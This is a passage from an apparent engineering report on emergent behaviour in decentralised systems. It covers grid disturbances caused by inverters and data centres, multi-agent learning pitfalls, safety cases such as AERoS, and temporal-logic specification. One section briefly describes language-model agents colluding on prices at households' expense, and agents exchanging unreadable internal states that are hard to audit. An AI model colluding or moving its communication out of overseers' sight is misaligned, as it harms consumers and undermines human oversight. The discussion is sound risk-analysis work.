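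The feared blackout never happened, and the 9-gigawatt figure came from a study of unfavourable conditions. Clean Energy Wire reports that the fix, staged reduction, has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped to steady the frequency in real disturbances.

### Data centres that left the grid together

Such a disconnection happened in Virginia on 10 July 2024. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. *Incident Review*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, reconstructs the next 82 seconds. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then reconnected it to test whether the fault had cleared. It was set to try three times at each end of the line. Each attempt met the same short circuit, so the area had six brief voltage dips, none longer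 than 66 milliseconds.

Nearby data centres had their own automatic protection, and many used a scheme that counts voltage dips and typically switches the building to backup power after three within a minute. The building then stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared, and it did not return for hours. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, which its operators had not anticipated.

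A sudden loss of demand raises voltage as well as frequency. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, which was no cause for concern, but operators had to bring the voltage down. NERC attributed most of the lost demand to the interaction between the line's reconnection sequence and the data centres' counters. Reconnecting a line is reasonable because many faults clear themselves, and disconnecting after repeated dips is reasonable because they are a fair sign that the supply is about to fail. As a commentary in Power Magazine put it, "no individual setting was wrong". The buildings tripped together because the industry had copied its designs from one campus to the next.

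A larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026, after a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line in the territory of Dominion, the local utility. The line's protection again worked as designed. PJM reported that 2,970 megawatts of data centres disconnected from the grid. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, put the total at approximately 3,800 megawatts, the largest event of its kind that PJM has experienced. The figures for the two waves are preliminary and add up to slightly more. Dominion's zone lost about 22% of its demand. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

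The second wave, 37% as large as the first, is more troubling because the reaction of the first group of data centres triggered it. A cascade like this dies out if each wave is clearly smaller than the one before. If each wave triggered another of equal size, the cascade would continue until nothing was left to disconnect. In this event, automatic equipment and operators also helped to stop it by bringing the voltage down.

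The hazard recurred even though it was already known. NERC warned in January 2025 that the risk could grow quickly, and PJM recorded another loss of about 1,500 megawatts that February. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards by the end of the year. That set will not include the crucial requirement, a minimum ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance, which PJM expects in 2027.

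### Agents that learn at the same time

An engineer with access to the inverters or the data centres could have read their rules, but agents that learn keep changing theirs. Ding and Pournaras describe decentralised MARL as a loop with three stages. First, each agent acts on its local observations, collects rewards and adjusts its decision rule, usually a neural network. It then sends neighbouring agents a summary of what it has learned, such as the network's parameters, but not its raw data. Finally, it combines their summaries with its own, for example by taking a weighted average.

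Individually safe agents can form an unsafe system because they share an environment. When one traffic junction changes its lights, it changes the traffic that the next junction is learning from. For example, cars might flow along one road from junction A to junction B. In each cycle of the lights, B can clear 10 cars with a short green or 15 with a long one. The table shows how B's queue changes per cycle.

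| | A releases 8 cars | A releases 18 cars |
|---|---|---|
| B uses a short green | 2 fewer cars | 8 more cars |
| B uses a long green | 7 fewer cars | 3 more cars |

B has been using a short green while A releases 8 cars per cycle, and B's queue has been shrinking by 2 cars per cycle. B then tries a long green just as A, which is also learning, happens to start releasing 18 cars, and B's queue grows by 3. In B's records, short greens shrink the queue and long greens lengthen it, so B returns to short greens. Its queue then grows by 8 cars per cycle and may eventually block the road back to A.

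B's conclusion is wrong, because the long green leaves five fewer cars whatever A does. Working out how much each agent's action contributed to a result is called credit assignment. A central trainer with access to both junctions could compare B's two options while holding A's behaviour fixed, but B cannot do this alone. Ding and Pournaras propose that neighbours exchange enough information for each agent to estimate what would have happened if it had acted differently. That would correct B's mistake, but it would not determine what B should be rewarded for. After an accident, a junction may need to hold a longer queue so that the whole road can recover, and a reward based on its own queue would penalise this.

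The underlying problem is non-stationarity. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that even a stable environment seems to shift from the viewpoint of one agent, because the other agents keep changing their behaviour. The average reward that an agent can expect from action a is

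V(a) = Σ P(b) × R(a, b)

where b stands for what the other agents do, P(b) for how often they do it, and R(a, b) for the reward when both happen. The physical system fixes R. The other agents' learning changes P, so an action that was best last month may not be best now.

Learning agents can also get stuck in a poor arrangement. Bhustali and colleagues tested this with the Climb Game, a standard puzzle in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward shown.

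| | Agent 1: X | Agent 1: Y | Agent 1: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: X** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: Y** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: Z** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is for both agents to choose X. But early in training, both are experimenting and choose almost at random. By the formula above, X then earns agent 1 an average of (11 − 30 + 0) / 3, or −6.3, while Z earns 3.7, so the agents learn to avoid X before they discover the benefit of choosing it together. When a single learner controlled both actions, it consistently found the best result. A method that gave the agents complete shared information but let each choose its own action consistently reached only 7.

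### The measured price of decentralisation

Bhustali and colleagues then measured what such failures cost in maintenance planning. They simulated a system of four deteriorating components, each with its own agent, which could do nothing, inspect or repair. The agents' shared aim was to minimise the long-run cost of repairs, inspections and failures. The system was small enough to compute a nearly optimal central plan for comparison. The price of decentralisation is the extra cost as a percentage of the optimum:

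price = (C_dec − C*) / C* × 100%

where C_dec is the cost under the agents' own decisions and C* the cost under the best central plan.

The experiment varied how many of the four components had to work for the system to function. The table, calculated from the published costs, shows the extra cost over the central plan. It covers the best training run of each of seven methods in which agents choose their own actions, and the best fixed rule for scheduling inspections and repairs.

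| Components that must work | Average of the seven methods | Best of the seven | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 0.3% | about 0% | 22% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 18% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 15% |
| 1 of 4 | 10.3% | 6.3% | 39% |

Decentralisation had almost no downside when every component was essential, but the downside grew as spare components were added. This is because an essential component needs maintenance whatever the other agents do, whereas with spares, the right action for one agent depends on which components the others are maintaining. The growing downside is a problem for infrastructure, which relies on spares to survive failures.

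A smaller example in the same paper shows this with exact numbers. Two pumps have failed, and either one could keep the water running. A repair costs 1 and a failure of supply costs 10. If an agent does nothing, the total cost is 10 if its partner also does nothing and 1 if its partner repairs, an average of 5.5. If the agent repairs, the total cost is 1 or 2, an average of 1.5. So both agents repair, at a total cost of 2, when one repair would have been enough. Bhustali and colleagues proved that two common methods, which build the group's score out of separate scores for each agent, make this mistake whenever the cost of failure is high enough. If the system needs both pumps, the same reasoning gives the right answer.

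The error with pumps is at least on the safe side. In the full experiment, some agents repaired too much, but others mistimed their inspections or left the system at greater risk of failing.

These results do not count against decentralisation itself, because the agents beat the best fixed rule at every level of redundancy and a central plan is not an option for a large system. The 6.3% figure also came from a method that trains its agents with central information and separates them afterwards. The two methods that kept training local as well, as Ding and Pournaras recommend for infrastructure, cost 8.6% and 14.9% more than the optimum when one component was enough. All these results come from simulations with at most four components. Nobody knows how large the gap would be for a fleet of 100,000, because nobody can compute the optimum needed to measure it.

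### Groups of language-model agents

Agents built on language models can also pass on mistakes through the messages and documents they exchange. Suppose a network company uses three such agents to plan car charging on a street. One reads maintenance notices, another writes the schedule, and another checks it. A notice limits the street's cable to 50 kilowatts, but the reading agent records 500. The scheduling agent lets 70 cars charge at once, drawing 490 kilowatts. The checking agent approves the schedule because it is within the recorded limit, and the cable overheats.

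The check failed because it relied on the same record as the schedule. Al-Refai and colleagues note that such groups often share a memory to keep every agent working towards the same goal. Shared memory prevents some misunderstandings, but it also lets one false entry mislead every agent. Even rare mistakes add up over a long chain. If each of ten handovers is correct 99% of the time, and no agent corrects an error, the final result is wrong in almost 10% of cases. An agent that checked the schedule against the original notice would do much better.

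Groups can also fail when every agent has its facts right. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort these failures by what the agents are trying to do:

- **Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate between agents that have the same goal. Two agents protecting one cable might both notice that it is near its limit and both stop all charging. Both then find plenty of spare capacity and restart everything, and the load swings up and down.
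- **Conflict** is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. Agents for two competing aggregators might each claim the cable early in the evening for fear of losing it to the other, although the night is long enough to charge every car.
- **Collusion** is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market. The aggregators' agents might settle on higher prices than real competition would allow, at the expense of households.

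Hammond and colleagues point out that agents may serve their owners faithfully and still clash, because the owners' interests differ, so better-behaved agents would not necessarily prevent conflict. They also list conditions that make all three failures more likely. Several of these conditions appeared in the power grid without any language model, including copies of one design that fail together and feedback loops in which systems adapt to one another.

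Researchers know much less about how often such groups fail than about how they might fail. Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare in early 2025, and criticised developers for testing AI systems in isolation when the systems would soon interact. By August 2026, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues found in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that organisations were deploying agents rapidly, with some beginning to deal with agents from other organisations. They also wrote that researchers often disagree about how to describe failures or estimate their frequency, even for single agents. Engineers can therefore use these categories to decide what to look for, but not to calculate a risk.

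### Unpredictable, or only costly to predict

People sometimes conclude from hazards like these that emergent behaviour cannot be predicted. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, quotes the remark that a system with emergent behaviour is like "a specification that says 'surprise me'". The remark could mean that no amount of information would be enough to foresee what the system will do, or only that foreseeing it takes more data, computing or effort than anyone has used so far. Assurance would be close to hopeless in the first case, but in the second it would depend on deciding how much of these resources to use and where.

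The power-grid cases support only the weaker claim. Predicting the charger surge takes one multiplication. Ecofys found the 50.2-hertz problem before any blackout, by studying the rules and counting the solar panels. The 2024 disconnection did surprise the grid's operators, because they lacked information about equipment inside their customers' buildings. NERC therefore advised requiring models of how large customers respond to disturbances, and studying how much demand a fault could remove.

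Sometimes a system has too many possible states to check. In the maintenance experiment, each component could be undamaged, badly damaged or failed, so four components had 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. With 100,000 components, the number of combinations has more than 47,000 digits, and no computer could check them one by one. Learning adds to the difficulty, because a prediction about the agents may not hold after further training.

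Chaos comes closest to justifying the stronger claim, but safety seldom depends on the detailed forecasts that chaos prevents. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until such forecasts fail, and Hammond and colleagues include chaos among the ways in which groups of agents can become unstable. Nobody can predict which charger will start in which second, but the operator doesn't need that prediction because their total demand still rises by about 2.9 megawatts per second.

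Engineers can also make a system easier to predict by restricting what agents may do. Winikoff describes this as a trade-off between adaptability and predictability, and in 2012 considered the right balance an unsolved problem. The loss of adaptability can be small, as with a charger that waits up to ten minutes. In Germany, engineers could tell that the new inverter settings were an improvement without forecasting every possible disturbance on the European grid. Once the inverters no longer share a threshold, a rise to 50.2 hertz cannot switch off 9 gigawatts at once, whatever caused the rise.

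## From requirements to a safety case

Engineers cannot test a charger fleet for trustworthiness directly, because the term does not specify what to measure. They first have to break it down into properties and turn each property into a requirement that the fleet can pass or fail. They can then argue from evidence that the fleet meets each requirement.

### What "trustworthy" includes

Researchers have drawn up different lists of properties. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) names seven factors. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 60 papers and standards and sorts the properties it finds into eight categories. Al-Refai and colleagues use the five dimensions introduced earlier.

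| Property | Abeywickrama and colleagues | Chance and colleagues | Al-Refai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No separate factor | Split between functionality and ethics | Safety |
| Working consistently | No separate factor | Functionality; reliability | Robustness and reliability |
| Coping with disturbance | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness and reliability |
| Changing its functions when necessary | Adaptation | Part of robustness | No separate dimension |
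| Resisting attack | Security | Security | Privacy and security |
| Being open to inspection | Explainability and accountability; verification; regulation | "Regulatability" | Transparency; accountability |
| Suiting users and other machines | No separate factor | Usability; compatibility | No separate dimension |
| Respecting human values | Ethics | Ethics | No separate dimension |

The lists overlap most on robustness, security and openness to inspection. Only Al-Refai and colleagues give safety its own heading, and only Chance and colleagues list compatibility, which includes the ability to share an environment with other autonomous agents. A fleet of chargers from several manufacturers would need that ability even if each manufacturer's product worked perfectly alone.

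The 2022 list also mixes properties of a system with things that people do to it, such as verification and regulation. A regulator can approve an unsafe fleet, so approval should count in a fleet's favour only to the extent that the evidence behind it is good.

To turn requirements into tests, Chance and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in the system, including users and regulators, first choose the properties that matter for its intended use and rate the risk of failing to meet each one. Engineers then look for a standard and a measure for each property. One checking method may be enough for a low-risk property, but a high-risk property needs several independent methods whose results agree. For some properties, such as fairness and cooperation, hardly any measures exist yet.

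### Where the properties conflict

Safety can conflict with performance. Chance and colleagues and Abeywickrama and colleagues both give the example of an automated car in a crowded market square. The car is safest standing still, but it would never reach its destination, whereas human drivers creep forward until people make way. Similarly, a fleet that never charged a car could never overload the grid, so it needs requirements to deliver the service as well as safety requirements.

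Abeywickrama and colleagues note that some definitions of fairness cannot all hold in one system. Suppose a street cable can deliver 20 kilowatt-hours overnight to two cars, one needing 10 and the other 30. Dividing the energy equally fills the first car but gives the second only a third of what it needs. Dividing it in proportion to need gives each car half of what it needs, but the shares are then unequal.

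Making a system easier to inspect can also limit its performance. Al-Refai and colleagues describe agents that exchange their internal numerical states instead of written messages. This lets the agents share more information, but people cannot read the exchange, which makes it harder to audit.

Chance and colleagues found no general rule for settling such conflicts, because the answer depends on the application and the local culture. In infrastructure, a reasonable approach is to set firm limits on danger first, then trade off the other properties within those limits. This doesn't resolve the case of the two car owners. Someone with authority has to choose a definition of fairness before engineers can test for it.

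### A requirement for the whole fleet

The fleet of 250,000 chargers that all start when the price drops at 10 p.m. needs a limit on how fast its demand can rise. One such requirement might read:

> After a fall in the electricity price, the chargers' combined demand shall rise by no more than 200 megawatts in any 60 seconds. This shall hold for at least 9,999 price falls in every 10,000, with up to 250,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts connected and grid frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz.

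It contains a threshold, a probability and a set of operating conditions. The figures are invented. In practice, the grid operator would base the threshold on how quickly power stations can respond.

Leaving out the conditions can make a requirement impossible to meet. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that tries to build a controller from this requirement alone reports that no controller can satisfy it, because a wall might move and hit the robot. The task becomes possible once an engineer adds the assumption that walls stay still, which a person would have taken for granted.

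### From the fleet to one charger

An individual charger cannot follow the 200-megawatt requirement directly because it does not measure or control the fleet's demand. Robot swarms pose the same problem because engineers can specify each robot in the usual way but not the swarm's emergent behaviour. Al-Refai and colleagues rate multi-agent designs based on language models "low" for both safety and accountability.

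Engineers therefore need a rule that uses only what one charger knows. One candidate is the random delay, spread evenly over T seconds. With the fleet's total of 1,750 megawatts, the average rise in 60 seconds is

1,750 MW × 60 / T

T must be at least 525 seconds to keep the rise within 200 megawatts. Britain's default of 600 seconds gives a rise of 175 megawatts. Random variation typically changes the number of chargers starting in a minute by only about 150, or 1 megawatt.

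Under another candidate rule, every charger starts at once but raises its power gradually from zero to 7 kilowatts over 600 seconds. The average rise is again 175 megawatts a minute, and the rule needs no random numbers. But if the chargers cannot run below, say, 1.4 kilowatts, all 250,000 would add 350 megawatts the moment they started. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on the chargers' minimum power, which is not part of the fleet requirement.

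The random delay looks like the better rule, but its derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The fleet stays small enough. With a 600-second delay, the rise reaches 200 megawatts at about 285,700 chargers. Beyond that number the fleet fails, although every charger still follows the rule.
- Nearly all chargers use the delay, and their delays are independent. If about 4,000 chargers (1.6% of the fleet) start at the same moment, the limit is broken. This could happen because owners have cancelled the delay or because a faulty update has given many chargers the same one.
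- Little else responds to the same price. If home batteries, heat pumps and other companies' chargers do, these chargers can meet their requirement while the grid still faces a dangerous surge. In that case verification would succeed and validation would fail.

In practice, the probability in the requirement restricts how often these assumptions can fail. Chance alone would break the limit only if about 3,500 more chargers than average started in one minute, which is more than 20 times the typical variation. Practically all of the permitted failures, one in 10,000 price falls, can therefore come from failed assumptions. If the price falls once a day, 10,000 falls take about 27 years. Suppose the manufacturer updates the software every month, and a faulty update synchronises the chargers for one day before someone corrects it. The requirement would then allow only one such fault in about 330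 updates.

A bench test of a single charger can show that it spreads its delays evenly, but not that its delays are independent of other chargers' delays, because that depends on the other chargers as well.

Even so, this derivation was unusually easy. The chargers don't react to one another, so their total demand is a simple sum. When agents do react to their neighbours, engineers usually have to propose a rule and then use proof or simulation to find out how the group behaves.

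### The parts of a safety case

A safety case brings the requirement, the reasoning and the evidence together. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and a safety case should last from the start of a system's development until the system is retired. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) links the spread of safety cases to disasters such as the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

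Hawkins illustrates the parts with an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The context defines the terms of the claim: which model of pump, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means. The argument is the reasoning by which lesser claims, if true, would establish the main one. Here the engineers divide the claim by hazard, and must show that they have sufficiently reduced the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. They continue dividing claims until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly.

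A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of this structure. Some defeaters, called rebuttals, are evidence that a claim is false. A 300-megawatt rise in the charger fleet's demand within a minute would rebut a claim that such a rise never happens. Others, called undercutters, give a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If engineers found that all their test chargers had run an old version of the software, the claim might still be true, but the tests would no longer support it. In the pump example, records from earlier pumps showed that some patients were allergic to the materials. The list of hazards did not include allergy, so the developers had to add it and argue that they had controlled it too.

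Safety arguments seldom prove their conclusions. Hawkins therefore recommends keeping the argument about risk separate from arguments about confidence, such as whether qualified people compiled the list of hazards. Mixing the two makes documents long, and readers can easily lose track of the main dangers. Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram in which boxes for claims branch down to the evidence.

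*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends that the main claim name the versions of the system and its models, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable level of risk. For the charger fleet, the software version is particularly important, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

### York's methods for learned and autonomous systems

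Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building safety cases for autonomous systems. Both provide argument templates that engineers fill in as they develop the system.

*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) covers a single component that has learned from labelled examples, such as software that recognises road signs. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Engineers define the component's role in the wider system, set its safety requirements, and check the data, the training, the finished model and its deployment. In the paper's example, the requirements for a sign detector come from what could go wrong on the road. Missing a stop sign has different consequences from detecting one that applies only to another lane, and a single accuracy score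 would not show this difference. Other teams have used AMLAS on pedestrian braking, wildfire alerts and software that recommends treatment for sepsis.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which covers a complete autonomous system, such as a delivery robot. Engineers begin by defining where and under what conditions the system may operate. Too little detail could mislead them. For example, a description of an office might mention "walls" but not their material, and some sensors cannot detect glass. The engineers then identify hazardous situations, define safe operation, and work down through the design, deriving requirements for each part. They also have to show that the system stays safe if it leaves its intended conditions.

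Neither method is sufficient for the charger fleet. AMLAS was designed for one component, and its developers recommend combining it with a method for the wider system, such as SACE. SACE covers how an autonomous system interacts with others, but explicitly excludes the additional problems of several systems working together. It is also limited to the work done before a system enters service.

### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

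*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapted the six stages of AMLAS to behaviour that emerges from a group. Its example is a cloakroom where a swarm of robots takes in, stores and returns jackets at public events of 50 to 10,000 people. The table shows the main inputs and outputs of each stage, and how much of the evidence for the cloakroom the paper supplied.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence for the cloakroom |
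|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Hazards and system safety requirements; descriptions of the venue, robots and intended group behaviour | Safety requirements for the whole swarm | Descriptions and an argument template |
| 2. Safety requirements | The swarm's requirements from stage 1 | Detailed requirements with thresholds; checks that they are suitable | 28 example requirements, an expert's review and simulations |
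| 3. Data | The detailed requirements | Rules for test data; a test environment; measures of success | Example rules and measures, but no results |
| 4. Group behaviour | Requirements, test environment and measures | Instructions for each robot; design log; test results | Two suggested ways to limit collisions, but no finished algorithm |
| 5. Verification | Requirements, instructions and test scenarios | A log of which requirements the swarm meets | Suggested methods, but no results |
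| 6. Deployment | The verified instructions and the stage 1 descriptions | A log of expected differences between tests and reality; results from realistic trials | A suggested type of trial site, but no results |

In stage 1, the engineers work out how one robot's failure could spread to its neighbours and become a hazard for the whole swarm, such as a blocked route. They also record what information each robot can get. The cloakroom robots have cameras and laser sensors, and use Bluetooth to get the approximate positions of nearby robots, but no robot has a view of the whole room.

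Stage 2 produced the most concrete results. Some requirements apply to the swarm as a whole, such as a limit of one collision above 0.5 metres per second in a day without faults. Others apply to each robot, which must travel at less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a member of the public. Separate limits apply when parts of the swarm fail. For example, if 10% of the robots lose all communication, serious collisions must not increase by more than 0.1%.

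That last threshold is precise but almost impossible to check. If the swarm averaged one such collision a day, a 0.1% increase would mean about one extra collision every 1,000 days. Engineers would need millions of simulated days to distinguish that increase from chance.

An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked all but one of them in simulation. The exception was the requirement that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that report their location to the robots. The simulation reproduced a laboratory measuring 4 metres by 4 metres, so it provides little evidence about an event with thousands of guests.

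Stage 3 sets out what fair tests would require. For instance, a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone. The requirement that engineers repeat simulations "a sufficient number of times" is less exact, because the paper does not suggest a number.

Stage 4 has to turn a requirement on the swarm into a rule for each robot. *AERoS* suggests that capping the robots' speed or fitting them with obstacle sensors could satisfy the collision limits, but it does not derive a particular cap or show that a cap would be enough. Slower robots hit each other less hard but spend longer in crowded aisles, so the number of collisions could rise or fall. The charger calculation could get from a group requirement to an individual rule with one formula because chargers do not get in each other's way.

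For stage 5, the paper matches methods to requirements. It suggests physical tests or simulation for faulty wheels, whose motion is hard to describe mathematically, and a probabilistic model for how long robots stand still. A later study, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), used requirements from AERoS for verification, so other work has begun to supply some of the missing evidence.

In stage 6, engineers test the real robots in realistic conditions, starting somewhere like a closed storage area, and must be able to shut down the entire swarm in an emergency. That safeguard suits a cloakroom swarm, but stopping every charger in the fleet could remove 1,750 megawatts of demand at once, the same type of hazard as the data centres leaving the grid together. Engineers adapting AERoS to infrastructure would have to treat the emergency stop itself as a hazard.

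*AERoS* acknowledges that it lacks a worked example of the whole process, and it leaves ethics, regulation and robots that learn individually to future work. It is best understood as a detailed plan for a safety case, with the early parts filled in.

### A safety-case fragment for the chargers

The main claim in a small part of a safety case for the charger fleet could be that a named version of the software meets the 200-megawatt requirement. The operating conditions in the requirement are the context for that claim. The argument is that if the four claims below are true, the formula for the random delay keeps the rise in demand within the limit.

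| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A. At most 250,000 chargers are connected, each drawing at most 7 kilowatts | Aggregator's register; product tests | The register omits chargers that another company enrolled |
| B. Each charger spreads its delays evenly over 600 seconds | Repeated bench tests on a sample | The sample ran an older version of the software |
| **C. The chargers' delays are independent (weakest link)** | 1,000 chargers receive the same price signal, and engineers compare their starting times | A later update gives many chargers the same delay |
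| D. At most 1% of owners cancel the delay | Usage records | A popular phone app begins cancelling it automatically |

Claim C is the weakest part of the safety case because its evidence describes today's software, while the requirement covers decades of price falls. Naming the software version in the main claim would be accurate, but the safety case would then expire with the next update. Refusing all updates would leave security flaws in place. The manufacturer could argue instead that its process for writing updates is reliable, but it would have to show that fewer than one update in about 330 synchronises the chargers. At one update a month, it would take 27 years to build up a record of that many updates.

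More bench tests would not help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the items share a cause of failure. A thousand chargers running the same program can all fail because of the same error.

Releasing updates in stages would help much more. The manufacturer could send each update to 1,000 chargers first and check their starting times after the next price fall. Even if the update synchronises all 1,000, and they start together with the 2,500 chargers whose owners have cancelled the delay, demand rises by about 197 megawatts in a minute. That is within the limit, and the manufacturer can stop the release. The claim then depends on somebody checking the starting times, which is much easier to demonstrate than almost never making a mistake.

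Claims C and D also affect each other. If 1.6% of owners cancelled the delay instead of 1%, they would use up the whole margin, leaving no room for a faulty update. An assessor who approved each claim separately could miss this.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Critics object that the developers of a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may look for evidence that supports this conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Hawkins reports that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made this criticism in several papers.

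The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. According to Haddon-Cave's official review, which he recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), the Ministry of Defence had paid the original manufacturers to write it. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had taken part, and few of them knew it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks unresolved or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

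The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The review concluded that the process had been "fatally undermined" by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Other safety cases probably share this problem. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence of how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators. Diagrams do not solve the problem either. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts several yards long and warned that complexity can give false comfort.

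However, the safety case did not create the danger, since the design flaws were decades old, but the review found that a careful one would have saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", writing them within the armed services and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. For the charger fleet, the equivalent would be involving control-room staff, installers and householders, who are likely to know how often people really cancel the delay.

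Hawkins responds by requiring developers to look for ways each new layer of the argument could be wrong before they go further. They can rebut a challenge, change the design, gather more evidence or arrange to monitor the problem in service. They also record the challenges they have answered, so that readers can judge whether they took the doubts seriously. In the charger fragment, the search for a defeater to claim C led to a safer way of releasing updates.

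Developers who are convinced that their system is safe may still choose easy challenges. Hawkins therefore adds review by people who did not write the safety case and may know of failures elsewhere. Independent review is not enough if reviewers check only the paperwork. Haddon-Cave noted that audits of safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance.

The remaining reply is to keep updating the safety case once the system is in service. Paterson and colleagues describe how this worked for a hospital system that helps to diagnose prostate cancer. Use of the system revealed that it could correctly detect disease but mark too little of the affected tissue. Its designers had not foreseen this hazard, and the discovery led the team to reconsider the original hazard analysis. For the chargers, obvious reasons to reopen the safety case would include the fleet approaching 250,000 members,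 a new manufacturer joining or a change in the tariff. Regular review also guards against the "safe anyway" assumption, since a rare fault can stay hidden through years of good service.

All these replies are sensible, but there is little evidence of how much they reduce bias. Hawkins demonstrated the method on a simplified example and left trials on complex systems with independent developers to future work. The objection is a strong reason not to accept a safety case merely because it exists, but a weaker reason to abandon safety cases, since engineers who never write their argument down can be just as biased and leave outsiders no argument to challenge.

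### Use on deployed systems

No published example appears to apply AMLAS, SACE or AERoS in full to a decentralised system in everyday service. AMLAS has come closest to everyday use, with the prostate system, but that is a diagnostic aid and not a group of agents. SACE excludes collaborating systems, and the published AERoS example does not reach deployment.

More recent work on swarms has not closed the gap. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) starts from the methods aviation engineers use to assure aircraft. It traces how component faults affect a drone's state of health, and how the swarm should reorganise itself in response. The paper describes this work as a conceptual framework with a theoretical safety argument.

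The gap may exist partly because there are few such systems to assess. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues argued in 2022 that existing standards assume fixed requirements, which keeps swarms and other systems with changing behaviour out of service. But without a deployment, nobody can produce the evidence that the last stage of AERoS requires. A regulator could break this deadlock by first approving only a fleet small enough that even its complete failure would not endanger the grid.

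## Proving properties of many interacting agents

Arithmetic was enough to show that a random delay limits how fast the fleet's demand can rise, because each charger acted independently. If the chargers instead monitor a shared street cable and start, slow down or stop according to what their neighbours do, simple arithmetic no longer gives the behaviour of the group. Engineers can then use formal verification, which means building a mathematical model of the agents and proving that a property holds in every case the model allows. A proof covers cases that nobody thought to test, but it applies to the model, which may differ from the real fleet.

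### Describing group behaviour in logic

Engineers need an exact statement of what a group should do before they can prove anything about it. In *On formal specification of emergent behaviours in swarm robotic systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005) used formal logic to specify the properties of a robot swarm, including emergent ones, and believed they were the first to do so.

Their example was the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together although no robot has data on its own position or that of any other. Each robot drives forward and counts the robots within radio range. If the count falls below a threshold, the robot turns round. When the count recovers, the robot turns in a random direction, so that the swarm does not collapse in on itself.

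Winfield and colleagues expressed the behaviour they wanted in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The formula □p means that p is true now and at every later moment, and ◇p means that p is true now or at some later moment. The combined formula □◇p means that at every moment, p is true or will become true later. In the swarm, p was the statement that every robot has another robot within range. The formula therefore allows robots to lose contact temporarily but not permanently.

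The charger fleet needs a safety property too. If R is the rise in its demand over the last 60 seconds, in megawatts, one such property is

□(R ≤ 200)

In words, demand never rises by more than 200 megawatts in 60 seconds. A recovery property for charger i is

□(pausedᵢ → ◇chargingᵢ)

Whenever the charger pauses, for instance to relieve the cable, it later resumes charging. The fleet needs both properties, because the recovery property alone would allow every paused charger to restart in the same second.

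Writing the properties in symbols also exposes gaps in them. "Later" sets no deadline, so a charger that resumed after ten years would pass. Engineers can add a limit, such as ◇≤30 for "within 30 minutes". The safety property is stricter than the requirement in the safety case, which allowed one failure in 10,000 price falls. Even perfectly random delays would violate □(R ≤ 200), because all 250,000 chargers could in principle pick the same second. A rule that relies on chance therefore needs a property that includes a probability.

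### How model checking works

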